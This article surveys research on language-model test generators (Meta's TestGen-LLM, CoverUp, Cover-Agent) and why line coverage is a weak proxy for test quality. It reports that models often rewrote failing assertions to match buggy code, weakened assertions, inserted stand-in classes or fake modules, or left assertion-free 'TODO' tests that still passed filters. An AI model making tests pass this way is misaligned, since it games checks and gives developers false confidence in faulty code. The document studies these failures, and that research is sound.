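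Suite size made little difference. The figure for branch coverage stayed at about 0.86 when the researchers limited every suite to five or ten tests. They think this is because each model wrote its suite for a single method, so the number of tests depended on how many the method needed. In the earlier studies, researchers had set the suite size themselves and picked the tests at random.

The link disappeared when the code was faulty. One method should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned "false" for "abc" stored as two different types. A model given this version asserted that the result must be false, but it wrote the correct assertion when given the corrected code. Mutation score did not help, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass, which excludes any test that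 exposes the bug.

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another way coverage can mislead. Of the model-written tests that failed in the study, 15.6% failed because of a wrong assertion. Such tests can still add to coverage, because the code runs before the assertion fails.

The low correlation within a single model is probably more relevant to training than the high correlation between models, because reinforcement learning compares attempts by the same model. The study differs from training, though, because Zhao and colleagues collected one suite per method from each configuration and did not compare repeated attempts at the same method.

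### From a correlation to a reward

Even a strong correlation in these studies would not justify a coverage reward, because a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines are rewarded for raising it (Goodhart's law). The developers in these studies were not rewarded for covering branches, and the prompts in the replication were simply requests for unit tests. In Zhang and Mesbah's five projects, the developers' tests contained two to five assertions on average. Developers who ran more code therefore usually checked more results too, because they wanted to do both.

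A coverage reward gives a generator no reason to add useful checks as it raises coverage. As training favours calls without checks, coverage can keep rising while the number of useful checks stays the same or falls. The correlation in the developers' tests is then weak evidence about the generator's tests. The avionics suites generated for coverage often found fewer faults than random ones, which is consistent with this.

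## Meta's TestGen-LLM: a coverage-increase filter in production

In late 2023, Meta began using coverage to decide which machine-written tests its engineers would see. Its tool, TestGen-LLM, used language models to generate new unit tests and discarded any that covered no additional lines of code. In *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the tool and tried it on Facebook and Instagram. They believed theirs was the first report of model-written code being used on an industrial scale with such guarantees of improvement.

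TestGen-LLM has a model write a candidate test, then keeps the test if it passes a series of filters and discards it otherwise, whereas EvoSuite improves its tests step by step. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (Alshahwan, Harman and colleagues, 2024) compares such filters to the fitness function of a search, but a filter gives only a yes or a no, so a test that covers one new line counts as much as one that covers a thousand. Tests that checked nothing passed the filters even though the tool did not train the models on the results, which meant they could not learn what passes.

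### From an existing test class to a proposal

TestGen-LLM gives a model a test class, which holds several test cases written by Meta's Android engineers, and prompts it to write an extended version. Meta used two of its own general-purpose models and four prompts. In the default prompt, Meta also included the code under test and asked for tests that would increase its coverage. In another, it asked for corner cases that the existing tests had missed. A third prompt left out the code under test and still produced a few tests that no other prompt produced.

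Each new test case then has to pass four checks:

1. It must build, meaning that it compiles within the app's existing code.
2. It must pass the first time it runs.
3. It must pass five times out of five. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails under identical conditions, and flaky tests are a serious problem in large companies.
4. It must run at least one line that no existing test of the same build target runs. A build target is a set of code that the build system compiles together, at Meta typically the contents of one directory.

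A test that passes all four goes to an engineer as a "diff", Meta's word for a proposed code change, with a description of the coverage it adds. The engineer decides whether it enters the production code. Because the tool only adds tests, it cannot reduce existing coverage.

### Why the tool discards failing tests

Alshahwan and colleagues discarded every test that failed, partly because they wanted the process to run without people until the final review. They acknowledge that a failing test may have found a fault, but they consider a wrong assertion more likely, and the tool cannot distinguish the two.

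Later measurements support their guess about wrong assertions, but also show that the rule discards tests that expose bugs. Meta did not release its code, so the company Qodo wrote an open-source version, described in *We created the first open-source implementation of Meta's TestGen–LLM*. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, ran that version on 287 faulty student programs. It discarded 470 tests that had exposed the bug, since they failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct solution. It also discarded 1,296 tests that failed on both, some of which may not have compiled. Even though every program contained a bug, only about one in four of the discarded tests had exposed it. The share is probably much lower in production code, where most functions work.

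Meta's own data also support this. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined tests from another Meta test generator that had failed on a new code change. Only 0.2% of them passed on the version before the change, as a test that caught a newly introduced bug would. This figure excludes tests that exposed older bugs, because those fail on both versions.

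### Why it counts only lines

JaCoCo can measure branch coverage, but Meta could not collect it at the scale of its testing, so the filter used only line coverage.

This makes a difference even for the shipping function. After a single test with an order of 60, TestGen-LLM could add nothing, because a test with an order of 10 takes a new branch but runs no new line. Suppose the programmer had written the same faulty rule with two "return" statements:

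```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Now the test with 60 leaves the last line unexecuted, and the filter will accept a test with an order of 10. A test for a corner case, which the prompts ask for, can therefore pass the filter only if the programmer gave that case its own line. Many corner cases do have one, and Alshahwan and colleagues mention early returns and special treatment of null values and empty lists.

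### Why it checks each test separately

The first version of TestGen-LLM checked whether the extended test class as a whole covered more than the original. For an initial trial, Alshahwan and colleagues submitted eight diffs to Meta's ordinary code review. One diff contained four new test cases that differed only superficially. All four had passed the check because the class had more coverage, although one would have been enough.

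Meta then changed TestGen-LLM to measure the coverage each test case adds. If four tests run the same new lines, the first adds coverage and the other three add none. This takes longer to compute, but it lets the tool combine tests from different models and prompts.

Both models still often wrote nearly identical tests with different names, possibly because Meta had set them to choose words with the least randomness. Later versions of the tool therefore compare the text of each new test with earlier ones and remove copies.

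### How many tests got through

Before the wider deployment, Alshahwan and colleagues ran the tool on 86 components of Reels and Stories, two Instagram products. Each component already had a human-written test class.

| Result for the test class | Share of the 86 |
|---|---|
| At least one new test that builds | 75% |
| At least one that also passes reliably | 57% |
| At least one that also adds line coverage | 25% |

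These percentages count test classes. The paper's abstract gives the same percentages for test cases, and a later passage gives 25% as the success rate per test case. That can't be right, because only about 4% of the test cases suggested in the same experiment passed every check. The rate for classes is much higher because a class counts as a success if one of many attempts works.

The deployment had a similar success rate per attempt. Across both apps, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts (4.1%) produced a test that built, passed reliably and added coverage. The rate was 5.4% for Facebook and 3.5% for Instagram. Alshahwan and colleagues suspect that the models did better on Facebook because it had about ten times as many human-written tests to learn from. Each accepted test also makes further success harder because it leaves fewer uncovered lines.

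Meta tried the tool at three "test-a-thons", events at which engineers set aside time to improve tests. This is what happened to the tests it submitted:

| Event in 2023 | Submitted | Accepted | Rejected or abandoned | Not reviewed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instagram, December | 42 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Facebook, December | 280 | 144 | 64 | 61 | 11 |
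| Total | 339 | 196 | 69 | 61 | 13 |

Alshahwan and colleagues report that developers accepted 73% of the recommendations, but they accepted 58% of all the submitted tests. The 73% figure roughly matches the table only if one excludes tests that nobody reviewed or that the tool's developers withdrew, which gives just under 74%.

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* also reports that the tool improved 196 of the 1,979 test classes it was applied to, or about 10%, although the abstract gives 11.5%. The table lists exactly 196 accepted tests, so the figure seems to be a count of tests accepted after human review, and the number of different classes improved may be smaller.

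Acceptance fell as the tool's developers became less involved. In November they submitted the diffs themselves to engineers who were busy testing the same parts of Instagram, and the engineers accepted 16 of 17. In December, two of the developers looked through the Instagram tests first, and the engineers, who knew that machine-written tests were coming, accepted 86%. The Facebook engineers received their tests without screening or preparation, and accepted 51% of all submissions, or 69% of those that were reviewed or abandoned. The Facebook results are probably the best guide to how the tool would do in everyday use.

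### One test with 1,326 lines

During the November event, 36 engineers added 105 diffs with unit tests to Instagram, including the 16 from TestGen-LLM. The tool ranked sixth among authors by number of tests but would have ranked first by lines covered, with 1,460 lines from 17 tests. The most productive engineer covered 1,047 lines with 40 tests.

A single test accounted for 1,326 of the lines the tool added to coverage, or 91%. It was the first test to call a method that runs code in many other places. The test reached 28 files that had no coverage and extended the coverage of 13 more. The median gain per test was 2.5 lines, and six of the 17 tests covered a single extra line. Alshahwan and colleagues consider the median the more realistic figure.

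The large test may be useful, but the number of lines it covers is a poor measure of how much it checks. One test can hardly verify what code in 41 files does, so most of that code probably ran without affecting any assertion. Zhang and Mesbah found a wide gap between the code that ran and the code that the assertions depended on, even in tests by careful developers.

A unit test normally replaces the other parts of the program with simple stand-ins, called mocks, so that it checks one part in isolation. Alshahwan and colleagues were also concerned that a test may lack mocks when most of its new coverage lies outside the class under test, and they planned to have the tool warn reviewers about such cases.

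A yes-or-no filter limits this problem because it treats this test, which added 1,326 lines of coverage, the same as a test that added one. A reward proportional to coverage would have heavily favoured this test. A model trained on such a reward would learn to look for calls that run as much code as possible, whether or not it could check the results.

### What passed the filters and people rejected

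The one test that failed review in November contained no assertion. The model had been writing a test for a function that was only partly finished, and where the assertion belonged it left a comment with the word "TODO". For the shipping function, such a test could look like this:

```python
def test_small_order():
    fee = shipping_fee(10)
    # TODO: add an assertion
```

If no other test called the function, this one would pass all four checks. It compiles, it passes every time because nothing in it could fail, and it runs new lines. If an engineer accepted it, it would also block a later test that checks the fee for the same order.

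At the December event for Instagram, reviewers rejected four tests:

- One had no assertion.
- One tested a getter, a method that only returns a stored value and leaves little to go wrong.
- Two checked several things at once, which breaks a common rule that a test should have a single purpose.

The tool's developers withdrew two others because they covered unimportant files. All six had added coverage as required. Coverage gives a line in an unimportant file the same weight as a line that handles payments.

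That makes two assertion-free tests among the 59 the tool submitted at the two Instagram events, or about 3%. The models wrote more, including a series of "TODO" tests for one class, each for a substantial function that no test had reached. Meta did not add these to its code. The paper gives no reasons for the 64 Facebook tests that engineers rejected or abandoned, so the share of assertion-free tests may have been different there.

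A simple extra filter that checked each test for an assertion would have caught the "TODO" tests, but not the test of the getter or weak assertions such as "the result is not None".

### What the developers say in its defence

Alshahwan and colleagues argue that the tests without assertions can still have some value. These tests keep the implicit oracle, meaning they fail if the code crashes, and Zhang and Mesbah's experiment without assertions showed that crashes alone can reveal many mutants. But such a test would not protect the shop's customers from a wrong shipping fee, because a wrong fee does not cause a crash.

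They also see these tests as templates. Adding an assertion to a finished test takes a person much less effort than writing the test from scratch, and a "TODO" test points to a function that needs attention. This works as long as the test stays a draft. Once the test enters the code base, coverage reports show the function as covered, so people and tools looking for untested code will skip it.

"Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta" calls line coverage "merely an expedient proxy" for improvement. The TestGen-LLM team expected mutation testing to do better, but thought it would be hard to run at Meta's scale because of the computation it needs. Meta later built a mutation-based system that limits the computation by creating a small number of mutants for a specific concern, such as privacy.

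Engineers could also verify the coverage that the tool reported. A reviewer told that a test covers an early return in a particular file can look at the file and decide whether that line matters. In the first trial, reviewers asked for more of this detail, and in November the engineer leading the event found that the coverage figures made tests easy to accept.

### Human review as the last filter

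Human reviewers found all the problems in the rejected tests, and TestGen-LLM depends on their review more than its guarantees suggest. Harman and colleagues explain that the engineer has to answer two questions: whether the test should pass on the current code, and whether it is likely to catch a future mistake. The four checks answer neither. Harman and colleagues therefore think that adding every passing test automatically would be risky, since a test that passes on faulty code gives people false confidence.

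They give an example of how easy it is to miss such a problem. A new product in a database should start with an empty list of suppliers, `locs`, and a test asserts `not locs`. In Python, this condition is true for an empty list but also for None, which means there is no list, so the test passes even if the program wrongly returns None. To notice this, the reviewer has to know Python well enough and also know that None would be wrong. Harman and colleagues say the check may take an engineer only seconds, which seems realistic for a missing assertion but optimistic for a case like this.

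Reviewers also tend to share the filter's preference for coverage. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) examined the comments on 191 tests from the mutation-based system. Engineers mostly accepted tests because they covered non-trivial code or handled a tricky corner case. The tests they rejected tended to add no coverage or cover only trivial code. An engineer who sees a coverage gain in a diff's description may therefore be more willing to approve it, which would make the review a less independent check on coverage than it appears.

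In the same study, engineers working on Messenger accepted 90% of the tests, while those working on WhatsApp accepted 56%, even though the WhatsApp engineers judged their tests at least as relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suspect that team culture explains the difference. An acceptance rate like TestGen-LLM's 73% therefore depends a good deal on who reviews the tests. It measures how often engineers found a test worth keeping and doesn't directly measure how many bugs the tests will catch.

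Review also takes time that people may not have. Nobody looked at 61 of the 280 Facebook tests (22%). The filters exist partly to keep engineers from spending time on useless tests.

### What the coverage filter threw away

In the experiment with 86 classes, requiring tests to increase line coverage reduced the success rate from 57% to 25%. So for roughly 28 classes, the models wrote at least one test that built and passed reliably, but none that also covered a new line. Alshahwan and colleagues found this drop particularly striking and called line coverage a stringent requirement.

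Some of the discarded tests were surely worthless, because the models often generated duplicates, which add only running time. But the filter also discards any test that checks already covered code better without adding coverage. If the shop's only tests were set A, which runs every line and asserts nothing, the filter would reject set C, which asserts the correct fees for two orders.

Foster and colleagues' system produced 571 tests, each of which caught an artificial fault that all the existing tests had missed. Of these, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM would have discarded them. Such fault-catching tests may well be less common among TestGen-LLM's own rejects, because the models that wrote the 571 were given a specific fault to catch.

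*Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution* (Shi, Gyori et al., 2018) raises the same concern about dropping seemingly redundant tests from existing suites. In up to 52.2% of the failed builds studied, the smaller suite missed at least one fault that the full suite had found.

The most direct evidence comes from Becker and colleagues, who ran the original TestGen-LLM with and without its coverage requirement for ten days in November 2025. They generated tests from the version of the code before a change, then ran them on the changed version. If a test passed before the change and failed after it, they counted a "weak catch", which may be a real bug or an intended change in behaviour. They compared the results with the 0.2% they had measured for tests that failed by coincidence:

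| Requirement for a test | Rate of weak catches compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Builds and passes | 10 times |
| Builds, passes and adds line coverage | 4 times |

So the tests that passed the coverage filter were less than half as likely to react to the next change as tests chosen without it. One possible reason is that engineers test the code they work on most. Lines without coverage may then be lines that nobody edits, so a test that adds coverage would be less likely to touch the next change.

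The comparison does not show that the discarded tests would have found more bugs, because Becker and colleagues did not separate real bugs from false alarms, where a test fails after an intended change. They also point out that without the coverage requirement, engineers have no assurance that a test adds value. The coverage filter remained in use, and by early 2026 TestGen-LLM had been running at Meta for two years, with regular updates.

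## CoverUp and Cover-Agent: feeding coverage gaps back to the model

TestGen-LLM discards a failed test without telling the model what was wrong with it. *CoverUp* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) describes a Python tool that sends the model the lines its tests have not reached and the errors they caused, then has it try again. This raises coverage considerably, but when a test fails because it has exposed a bug, the tool also instructs the model to change the test.

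### The loop step by step

1. CoverUp runs the project's existing tests, if there are any, and records which lines and branches they miss.
2. It selects a piece of code that contains some of the gaps. This is usually one function, or a whole class if the class is short.
3. It sends the code to a language model, marks the lines involved, and asks for tests that run them. The prompt also asks for assertions, and the model can look up definitions from elsewhere in the project.
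4. It runs the new tests several times to catch flaky ones and measures coverage again.
5. If the tests pass and add coverage, it saves them.
6. If a test fails, CoverUp returns the error message and tells the model to correct the test. If the tests pass but add nothing, it lists the lines and branches that still did not run.
7. After at most two follow-up prompts, it moves on to the next piece of code. The user can later run the whole process again on the remaining gaps.

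CoverUp counts branches as well as lines, so if the shop's only test used an order of 60, CoverUp would keep a new test with an order of 10, whereas TestGen-LLM would reject it.

In the developers' evaluation, 60% of the successful tests came from the first prompt, 27% from the second and 12% from the third.

### How Cover-Agent differs

Cover-Agent, the open-source version of TestGen-LLM, also works in rounds, but it drops failed tests instead of repairing them. According to Qodo, the user supplies a source file, its existing tests, a coverage report and a target such as 90%. The model writes more tests in the same style, and Cover-Agent keeps those that build, pass and add coverage. It then updates the report and repeats until it reaches the target or the maximum number of rounds. A developer can review all the new tests at the end.

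Qodo noticed that models kept proposing tests that the tool had already rejected, so it added a list of failed tests to the prompt. Mathews and Nagappan warn that this may steer the model away from the code most likely to contain bugs. For the shipping function, a model might write a test that correctly expects free shipping on an order of 50. The test fails and goes on the list, and the model moves on to other amounts.

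In the 2024 SE Radio podcast interview *Itamar Friedman on Automated Testing with Generative AI*, Friedman, Qodo's chief executive, said the company left out repair of failed tests because it wanted to reproduce Meta's method first. He thought repair might be worthwhile, since a corrected test could reach a new branch.

### How much coverage the feedback adds

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger compared CoverUp with two earlier tools, running all three on GPT-4o. CodaMosa uses Pynguin's search and prompts a language model for a test when the search stalls. On about 100,000 lines of Python on which Pynguin had performed poorly, CoverUp covered 60% of lines and branches and CodaMosa 45%. The other tool, MuTAP, prompts a model for assertions that kill mutants. On 163 small functions, CoverUp reached 90% and MuTAP 77%, though MuTAP is not designed to maximise coverage. The evaluation measured only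 coverage, so it does not show which tool's tests find more faults.

Assertions can make coverage harder to achieve. For example, the researchers left mimesis, a library that generates random data, out of the benchmark because it is hard to write tests for it that aren't flaky. CodaMosa's original evaluation included mimesis, but its tests contained no assertions, so unexpected random values could not make them fail.

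The researchers also switched off parts of CoverUp to see how much each contributed:

| Version of CoverUp | Line and branch coverage |
|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% |
| Without information about coverage gaps | 58.8% |
| Without context from the rest of the project | 53.3% |
| Without repair after errors | 44.3% |
| Without any of the three | 34.0% |

Removing repair lowered coverage more than ten times as much as removing the information about gaps did. That information mainly prevented wasted work. By the third run, when the easy code already had tests, 67% of the test functions written with the information increased coverage, compared with 12% of those written without it.

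A newer comparison also suggests that most of the benefit of feedback comes from error messages. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, tested CoverUp and three other tools on 393 Java classes. Their baseline used a plain prompt for full coverage of one method at a time. The model then received error messages and repaired its tests for up to five rounds, but got no information about which lines remained uncovered.

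| Model | Plain prompt with repair: line, branch, mutation score | CoverUp: line, branch, mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50%, 35%, 34% | 39%, 25%, 26% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52%, 38%, 37% | 37%, 25%, 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60%, 50%, 46% | 42%, 33%, 28% |

The plain prompt did better overall than CoverUp with every model and needed slightly fewer requests. But the researchers ran CoverUp's method through ChatUniTest, a Java tool, rather than the original Python program, and results varied widely between projects. In one project, using GPT-4o-mini, CoverUp covered 84% of the lines and the plain prompt covered 50%.

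Information about gaps seems to matter more when code is hard to reach. *Planning to Explore* (Amayuelas, Laakom and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of code that runs only after a program has loaded other modules, created objects and accepted an input. Each of these steps may add no coverage, so a method that always picks the test with the largest immediate gain may not take them.

Their method, CovQValue, shows the model a map of the branches reached so far and has it propose three plans, each with several tests. The model then estimates two numbers for each plan:

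> score = new branches expected now + 0.5 × further branches the plan would make reachable

A plan scores 22 if it is expected to reach 12 branches now and open up 20 more, so it beats a plan that is expected to reach 15 and open up none. CovQValue runs the plan with the highest score, updates the map and starts again.

The researchers tested it on 93 modules from popular Python packages, chosen partly because they require such preparation. With Gemini 3 Flash, tests picked at random reached an average of 43 branches. Adding the map raised the average to 52, and adding the planning raised it to 72. Choosing the test that looked best at the moment reached only 42. The researchers describe CoverUp as a method of this kind, but they did not run it. Their results also measure only how much code the tests reach.

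### What the model can do when an assertion fails

Suppose the shop's function comes with a comment saying that orders of 50 or more ship free. CoverUp asks for a test that makes the condition false. The model reads the code, picks an order of 50, and takes the expected fee of 0 from the comment. The test fails because the function returns 5. CoverUp sends back the error with the instruction "Modify the test to correct it". The model now has several options:

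| Revised test | Result on the faulty code | What CoverUp does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 gives 5 | passes and covers the new branch | saves it |
| 10 gives 5 | passes and covers the new branch | saves it |
| the fee for 50 is not None | passes and covers the new branch | saves it |
| 50 gives 0, as before | fails | asks again, then gives up |

The first revision asserts that the buggy behavior is correct, the second avoids triggering the bug, and the third has an assertion too weak to catch it. Only the unchanged test exposes the bug, and it is the only one that CoverUp rejects. The prompt lets the model change the test but not the code, and gives it no way to report that the code may be wrong.

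In CoverUp's loop, the model may start with the correct expected value and then replace it with whatever the code returns. EvoSuite also records whatever the code returns, but it has no correct expected value to start from.

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger give a real example of such a prompt. A model had written a test for a text-formatting function, expecting it to ignore the spaces around a placeholder when measuring its length. The test expected a length of 11, but the function returned 13. After receiving the error, the model produced a test that CoverUp could use. The function may well have been right to count the spaces, but CoverUp would have sent the same instruction if the function had been wrong.

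Models can also produce passing tests without settling on an expected value. Konstantinou and colleagues found that some responded to errors by adding classes meant to override parts of the program. A test can then pass while checking the replacement. Extra classes or interfaces appeared in 3.9% of the files generated with CoverUp's method, and some were empty placeholders.

*LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (Pressato, Elmoazen et al., 2026) reports related problems from running CoverUp with GPT-5-mini on 13 Python projects. Some tests replaced complicated objects with stand-ins that behaved differently. Others inserted fake modules and checked whether the program could import them. CoverUp also generated tests for lines containing only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing.

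### An experiment with 287 faulty programs

Mathews and Nagappan included CoverUp and GitHub Copilot in the same experiment in which they counted Cover-Agent's discarded tests. They used 287 faulty programs that students had written for four assignments in an introductory Python course at the National University of Singapore. Each program worked for some inputs and failed for others. The researchers gave each tool the faulty code and had it write tests from scratch. Cover-Agent and CoverUp used GPT-4o. Copilot served as a comparison because it writes tests without running or filtering them.

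The researchers then ran the tests on both the faulty program and a correct solution to the same assignment:

| Result | Copilot | Cover-Agent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for which the tool delivered tests | 287 | 287 | 91 |
| Tests expose the bug | 194 (68%) | 0 | 0 |
| Tests pass on both versions | 15 (5%) | 116 (40%) | 29 (32%) |
| Tests pass only on the faulty version | 12 (4%) | 171 (60%) | 62 (68%) |
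| Tests fail on both versions | 66 (23%) | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected attempts that exposed the bug | none rejected | 470 | 400 |
| Rejected attempts that failed on both versions | none rejected | 1,296 | 235 |

Cover-Agent and CoverUp have zeros because, by design, neither keeps a test that fails on the code it was given. Of CoverUp's 635 rejected attempts, 400 (63%) were correct tests that failed only because of the bug. CoverUp either asked the model to correct these tests or, after the last attempt, dropped them.

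Mathews and Nagappan expected repair to be riskier than discarding, because repair can turn a correct test into a fault-enforcing one. The results only partly support this. CoverUp produced fault-enforcing tests for 68% of the programs for which it delivered tests, compared with 60% for Cover-Agent. But CoverUp's repairs failed for 196 programs, which ended up with no tests. Across all 287 programs, CoverUp left fault-enforcing tests in 22% and Cover-Agent in 60%.

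The percentages for delivered tests also count whole suites, so one wrong expected value is enough to put a suite in the fault-enforcing row, even if its other tests are fine. Copilot's 4% is probably too low, because a suite with one test that exposed the bug and another that enforced it would fail on both versions and appear in a different row.

Copilot may have succeeded partly because the programs were short classroom exercises. Models can often guess what such an exercise should do, even from a faulty solution, but this is harder with a company's internal code. When Mathews and Nagappan gave Copilot a function called `find_sum` that wrongly added 1 to every result, all five assertions it wrote repeated the mistake.

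They also tried Cover-Agent and CoverUp on a few bugs from real projects. SymPy, a mathematics library, had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 for more than three years. Both tools discarded tests that encoded that digit. In the web framework Django, a function that reports how long ago something happened crashed on dates with time zones. The tools stopped after reaching high coverage, without testing different time zones.

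*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports a similar gap for programs that language models wrote. The generated tests were reasonably good at triggering faults but detected very few, mainly because their expected values were wrong.

### The case for repairing or discarding failed tests

The developers of both tools say the tools are for regression testing. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger write that test generators generally assume the code is correct and aim to prevent future bugs. Friedman told SE Radio that Cover-Agent does only regression testing, so if a test passes, "we do want it".

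Friedman also acknowledged the limits of coverage, giving the example of a sorting test that checks only how many elements come back. He considered coverage a proxy, and perhaps a vanity metric, but said nobody had yet come up with anything better. He wanted a person to review the tests at the end.

On working code, a failed test is usually a bad test. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, only 53% to 66% of the tests for individual methods compiled and passed, depending on the model. They think wrong expected values were the main reason compiled tests failed, though faulty stand-ins for other parts of the program also contributed. The CoverUp paper describes a clear case of a faulty test, for the mimesis library. A model wrote the blood groups O+ and O− with a zero instead of the letter O, so the test failed whenever the library randomly chose one of them.

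Showing every failure to a developer would also take a lot of their time. In the tool's documentation, Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger give an example run on Flask, a popular web framework. CoverUp raised coverage from 90.9% to 94.4% in about a minute, for about $4. It counted 55 good results, 20 useless ones and 122 failures. A developer looking for bugs would have had to sort through all 122 failures, many of which probably came from mistakes in the tests.

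Pressato and colleagues reduce this burden by ranking possible bugs. Their tool, IssueSpecter, also starts from uncovered code but asks the model to look for defects rather than write tests. It produced 10,467 reports for the 13 projects and selected the ten most important for each. The researchers judged 38% of the selected reports to be real bugs and 15% to be invalid, and the rest needed further investigation.

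They also examined 168 of CoverUp's tests and judged that 33% pointed to a real bug and 24% were invalid. Only six of the real bugs also appeared in a set of 168 reports from IssueSpecter. So a person can sometimes find a bug by reading tests written for coverage, although these judgements came from the developers of a competing tool.

The regression argument is weakest for new code, which nobody has yet had reason to trust. Fault-enforcing tests added at that stage can also persist through later changes, as Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. Human review helps less than it could, because the reviewer normally sees only the tests that passed. Mathews and Nagappan had to access the tools' internals to collect the rejected ones. A reviewer would have more reason to question a test asserting that 50 gives 5 if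 the tool also showed that the model had first expected 0.

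## Tests generated from faulty code in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

A fault-enforcing test can go unnoticed in a project for months, then cause harm when somebody corrects the fault and the test fails. Charoosaei and colleagues measured this risk in three large Python projects, SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They planted faults in real code changes, had a language model write tests for the changed lines, and followed those tests through later changes. The tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as likely to enforce the fault as to reveal it.

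### How the experiment worked

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which other developers review before merging it. The researchers took 145 merged pull requests, 50 each from SciPy and Qiskit and 45 from pandas. In all of them, the project's tests had left some changed lines uncovered. The procedure had five steps:

1. They created 60,780 mutants of the changed functions and of neighbouring methods in the same class. Each mutant altered a calculation, comparison, logical connective, constant or return value.
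2. They ran the project's own tests and dropped every mutant that a test caught, assuming that developers would not have merged such a change.
3. They showed a language model the original and the mutated function and gave it eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. If it failed, they dropped the mutant, which may have been equivalent to the original. This left 17,538 faults.
4. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and could revise it over up to six rounds, until it passed on the faulty code and covered those lines. It never saw the correct version.
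5. They ran the resulting test on both the faulty version and the version the project had really merged, which they treated as correct.

If a pull request had correctly introduced the shop's shipping rule as "total >= 50", one mutant would be "total > 50", which is the bug in the shipping function.

The fourth step imitates ChaCo, a tool for testing the uncovered lines of pull requests (Zhou, Paltenghi and colleagues, *Change And Cover*, 2026). ChaCo assumes that the pull request contains no bugs, and the experiment shows what can happen when there are some.

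### Four kinds of test

With two versions of the code, a test can have four outcomes:

| Category | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Example for the shipping function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 50 gives 0 |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 50 gives 5 |
| Weak | passes | passes | 10 gives 5 |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 10 gives 0 |

"Weak" here means only that a test misses the planted fault. The test "10 gives 5" has an exact, correct assertion and would catch other mistakes.

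Like CoverUp and Cover-Agent, ChaCo accepts a test only if it passes on the given code. When that code is faulty, fault-revealing and invalid tests both fail, so every accepted test is either weak or fault-enforcing. To examine the tests this rule discards, Charoosaei and colleagues also kept those that still failed after the last round.

| Category | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
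| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

These shares are lower than those a developer using such a tool would see, because they include failing tests, which the tool would have discarded. Among the tests that passed, 21% enforced the fault in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas. Among those that failed, only 11% to 14% revealed the fault, so a developer reading the failures would mostly find bad tests.

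All these percentages apply to code with a fault that the project's tests had missed. Most code changes probably contain no such fault, so the share of fault-enforcing tests in an ordinary project would be much lower. The rates also varied widely between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test, and in some of those most tests were fault-enforcing. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.4% to 26.2%.

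Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected the code to raise an exception. In one SciPy example, a mutation reversed the check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test that required this error. Even without the tests that expected exceptions, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by a factor of 2.6 to 4.3.

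### What happened after later changes

The researchers followed 2,480 pairs, each made up of a fault and a test that enforced it, through up to 49 later pull requests. After each one, they applied the same mutation to the new code and ran the test with and without it. By the end, 86% of the tests in SciPy, 83% in Qiskit and 91% in pandas still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others were no longer counted because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault, because newer code crashed on the faulty value.

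Much of this persistence follows from the simulation's design, because nobody edited the generated tests and the researchers put the fault back after every change. Their check of the projects' own tests is more informative. At some later point, a developer's test failed on the fault for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. In a real project, those failures would have given developers a chance to find the fault.

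In a further experiment, Charoosaei and colleagues let faults accumulate. They started from one pull request and moved through the later ones, adding a randomly chosen fault and its fault-enforcing test wherever they could, with at most one fault per file. Across 246 such runs, the code ended up with an average of 13 faults in SciPy and between 10 and 11 in the other two projects, with a maximum of 24. Generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults at the end. The other faults made a test stop accepting its own fault in only 55 of 44,974 checks.

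The projects' own tests detected 30% of the accumulated faults in SciPy, 14% in Qiskit and 21% in pandas. Some other faults coincided with test failures that occurred only when all the faults were present, so the researchers could not tell which fault was responsible. Counting all of these would raise the figures to 57%, 34% and 41%. Low detection was likely because the experiment used only faults that the projects' tests had already missed. The researchers describe the experiment as a deliberately adverse stress test, not a picture of how real faults build up.

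### Do models describe the code or its purpose?

The accepted tests can't reveal the fault because they have to pass on the faulty code. Weak tests would also have met that requirement, yet many of the accepted tests assert the faulty behavior. One likely reason is that the model takes the expected value from the code it is given.

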